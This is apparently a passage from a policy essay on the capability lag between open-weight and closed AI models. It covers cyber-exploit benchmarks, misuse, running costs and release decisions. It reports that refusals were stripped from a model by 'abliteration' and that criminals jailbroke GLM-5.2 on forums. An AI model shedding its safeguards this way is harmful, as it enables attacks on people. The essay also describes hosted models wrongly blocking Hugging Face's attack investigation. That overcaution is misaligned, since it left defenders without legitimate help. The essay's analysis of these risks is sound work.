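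The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or working out how a program operates, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it.

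AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has only a few such simulations. A model can also stall in a simulation either because it can't break into a particular machine or because it can't sustain a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so neither model's progress shows how it would do against a well-protected company. But AISI's result on the short tasks agrees with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

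More recently, Lee and Barry (2026) put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a version of Epoch's index for cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has grown since July. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

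Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, presumably because developers can't tune a model for questions they haven't seen. If Epoch's general figure of four months is understated by the same factor, the gap is nearly eight months. Private tests may overstate the gap, though, because some companies that serve open-weight models run them badly, which lowers their scores.

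### What defenders can do in a few months

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Whether it is long enough depends on how long the defence takes. If the lag is six months, a defence that takes three months is ready before the open-weight equivalent arrives. A defence that takes three years leaves defenders vulnerable for two and a half years, and doubling the lag would shorten that by only six months.

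Some software makers can fix many security bugs in a few months. After getting early access to Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The model accounts for only part of the increase, because Mozilla had also become much better at steering models and filtering out false leads, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

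A security fix protects people only once they have installed it, and until then it can help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had similar results with Mythos Preview, which built 8 exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

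A company that finds hundreds of flaws in a month has to get hundreds of fixes onto people's machines quickly. A browser that updates itself can install them right away, but a hospital with old equipment probably can't. So even for software, a few months to install fixes will protect some users much better than others.

Vaccines take longer because their makers have to know which pathogen to target, test a vaccine on people, manufacture it and distribute it. Amodei expects biological defences to take years. A lag of four to eight months would be too short for that, although it might give sellers of synthetic DNA time to improve their screening. This is an inference from how the defences work. The lag figures are for general ability and hacking, and the lag in dangerous biological skills could be different.

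### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that attackers now had access to a model similar to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners in April. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, on a benchmark built from flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance.

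Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time on a harder internal test, and Mythos Preview 6 per cent. Two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find unknown flaws in a browser. The model combined these flaws into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

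Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI's independent assessment, published on 17 September, also found GLM-5.3 able to automate exploits at a level similar to Mythos.

These results imply a lag of about four months, shorter than Lee and Barry's estimate for the same model. The lag may be shorter because GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits than at the other skills in Epoch's index. Axios reports that Chinese labs are fine-tuning their open-weight models for cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 had caught up with a model from April, but by late September OpenAI had begun offering GPT-6 Astra, so the controls on the strongest hosted model were probably still blocking help that GLM-5.3 couldn't give.

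Fasano and colleagues then used a technique called abliteration to remove most of the refusals from a copy of GLM-5.3. According to Tom's Hardware, the copy refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests. The outlet was not surprised, because such copies are common, and doubted that many people could run one at a workable speed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models.

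Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered Anthropic on 6 October. Z.AI had released the model's weights more than a month earlier, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models, although Amodei opposes such a ban too.

The lack of attacks is some evidence against the warning, but not much after so short a time. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance of a publicly attributed attack in those weeks if the warning was right, and a 5 per cent chance if it was wrong. Someone who had given the warning a 50 per cent chance of being right should now lower that to about 42 per cent. The true chances are unknown, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, so the lack of publicly attributed attacks is weaker evidence than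 it would otherwise be.

### Which models misusers choose

Nobody has measured how many blocked misusers switch to open-weight models, and the published evidence is indirect. Many misusers have chosen hosted models. In every misuse case in Anthropic's September *Threat intelligence report* (2026), people used Claude, although they could have downloaded open-weight models. They may have wanted a better model or one that was easier to use. But Anthropic sees only its own customers, so it would have found cases like these no matter how many other people had switched.

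In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that attackers had held back from using hosted models because providers could discover their techniques, goals and targets. He considers GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model widely regarded as able to carry out long tasks by itself, so attackers can now avoid this exposure. If he is right, monitoring had deterred attackers it never caught, and that deterrence began to weaken in June 2026. He infers the attackers' motives and words this claim cautiously.

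Criminals have shown some signs of interest. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, and that some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. Axios also reported that in August, researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is evidence of use as well as interest, but an open-source agent can run on a hosted model, so the attackers may not have used open weights.

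How much capability a misuser loses by switching probably depends on the task. According to Anthropic's September report, AI poses more risk across an entire attack than in building exploits, because it lets attackers work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. If much of that work doesn't require the best model, ordinary criminals could switch to an older open-weight one without losing much capability. Someone attempting a task that only the newest models can do would lose much more. These are inferences too, and a survey of the models that investigators find in real attacks would be better evidence.

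### The cost of running a large model

Downloading a model's weights is much easier than running them. In April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open-weight equivalent would not give everyone its abilities, because an attacker would also need a great deal of computing power and software that lets the model use tools effectively. He guessed that such a model might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at around $10,000 a day, though he asked readers not to rely on the exact figures.

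Tse and colleagues likewise think that misuse of the largest open-weight models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups. The high cost of running these models limits everyday harm more than tail risk, because it keeps out casual misusers but not a state or a rich criminal group.

Recent results suggest that attackers can do a lot with smaller or cheaper models. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, combined a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome with another known flaw to make a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model work, and cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings could run the model day and night. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with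 Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

However, the $20.40 figure and AISI's estimates are based on what companies charge to run a model on their own servers, where many customers share the hardware and the company may be able to monitor them. Someone who wants privacy has to buy or rent whole machines. At Lambert's guess of $10,000 a day, eight hours would cost about $3,300 and a month about $300,000. A ransomware gang could easily pay for a day, but few individuals could pay for a month.

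Misusers can avoid part of this cost. Some companies that serve open-weight models promise not to record what customers send, and the Chinese spies described earlier ran models on their victims' cloud accounts. Hardware requirements also fall over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year. For people with little money, Lambert's barrier is therefore mostly a delay on top of the capability lag.

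Despite his argument about cost, Lambert accepts that releasing text models above some level of hacking ability might become "morally grey". He also considers a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed models and their open equivalents a good balance between safety and openness. Most of the measured delays are 6 months or less.

### Alexander's case for waiting

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months. He says this lag has held for several years and expects it to last. He relies on it mainly when discussing AI systems that turn against people, arguing that if the closed models are safe, they will have six months to warn people and prepare before open-weight models become equally dangerous.

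His argument about misuse is mostly political. Governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly after them, so he would rather not put political effort into restricting open-weight models in advance. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with these models, and governments to ban the models long before the internet collapses.

Bioterrorism worries him more, but he notes that most bioterrorists are very bad at it. Among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first and provoke a reaction.

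Alexander raises what he considers the strongest counterargument, that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no small attack before AI makes much larger ones possible. Suppose attempts occur on average once every two years, and AI takes one year to go from doubling their effect to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of at least one attempt during that year is only about 39 per cent. He replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent, and that damage from hacking would get people's attention anyway.

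A ban after the first disaster would also leave misusers with every model they had already downloaded. Waiting for such a warning before acting is therefore riskier with open weights than with hosted models, which a government can still order companies to withdraw.

### OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI assessed how much risk it would add by publishing gpt-oss-120b. It fine-tuned the model for harmful use to estimate the worst case, then compared it with existing models. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models, on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The open-weight DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. OpenAI published the weights even though, according to Zhang, it thought the release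 could add new biological risk.

Fine-tuning the model first was sensible, because anyone who wanted to misuse it could do the same once they had the weights. But the comparison with o3 is not very reassuring, because OpenAI could filter and monitor o3's use.

The comparison with R1 and K2 is a better argument, since anyone could already download those models. But models with equal scores can differ in how many people can run them. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so many more people can afford to run OpenAI's model. If Lambert is right that computing power limits misuse, a smaller model with the same abilities adds risk that the scores don't measure.

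Comparing each release with the latest one can also approve a series of small increases, which is the "boiling frog" problem. Epoch's scores for five open-weight models show how easily this could happen:

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
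| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

Each model's range overlaps with the next one's. At every step, a developer could have honestly claimed that its model was not clearly more capable than one people could already download. But the ranges for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.6 don't overlap, and their scores differ by 9.4 points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, not danger, and these developers may not have reasoned this way.

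Hosted providers can use the same reasoning, as Anthropic did when it compared Fable 5 with weaker models during the suspension. That comparison was a fair response to one narrow jailbreak. But if every provider relaxed its controls to match what was already available elsewhere, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

### Help that hosted models refused to give

Open-weight models can also help people whom hosted controls block by mistake. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack using advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. The Next Web reports that it used GLM-5.2, the same model that hackers were discussing on Russian-language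 forums.

A company responding to a cyberattack may not have time to apply for special access to a hosted model. It may also prefer to keep the evidence on its own machines, since records of an attack can contain passwords and customers' data. Tse and colleagues say that defenders who run open-weight models themselves can respond faster and depend less on a few closed providers.

But defenders don't necessarily gain as much as attackers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

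Hugging Face's experience is better evidence for keeping existing open-weight models available than for publishing stronger ones. The company already had GLM-5.2, so another model of the same ability would have done little more for it or for attackers. A stronger one might have helped both. Hosted providers could supply some of the same benefit by approving incident investigators in advance, but a small company might not think to apply until an attack was under way.
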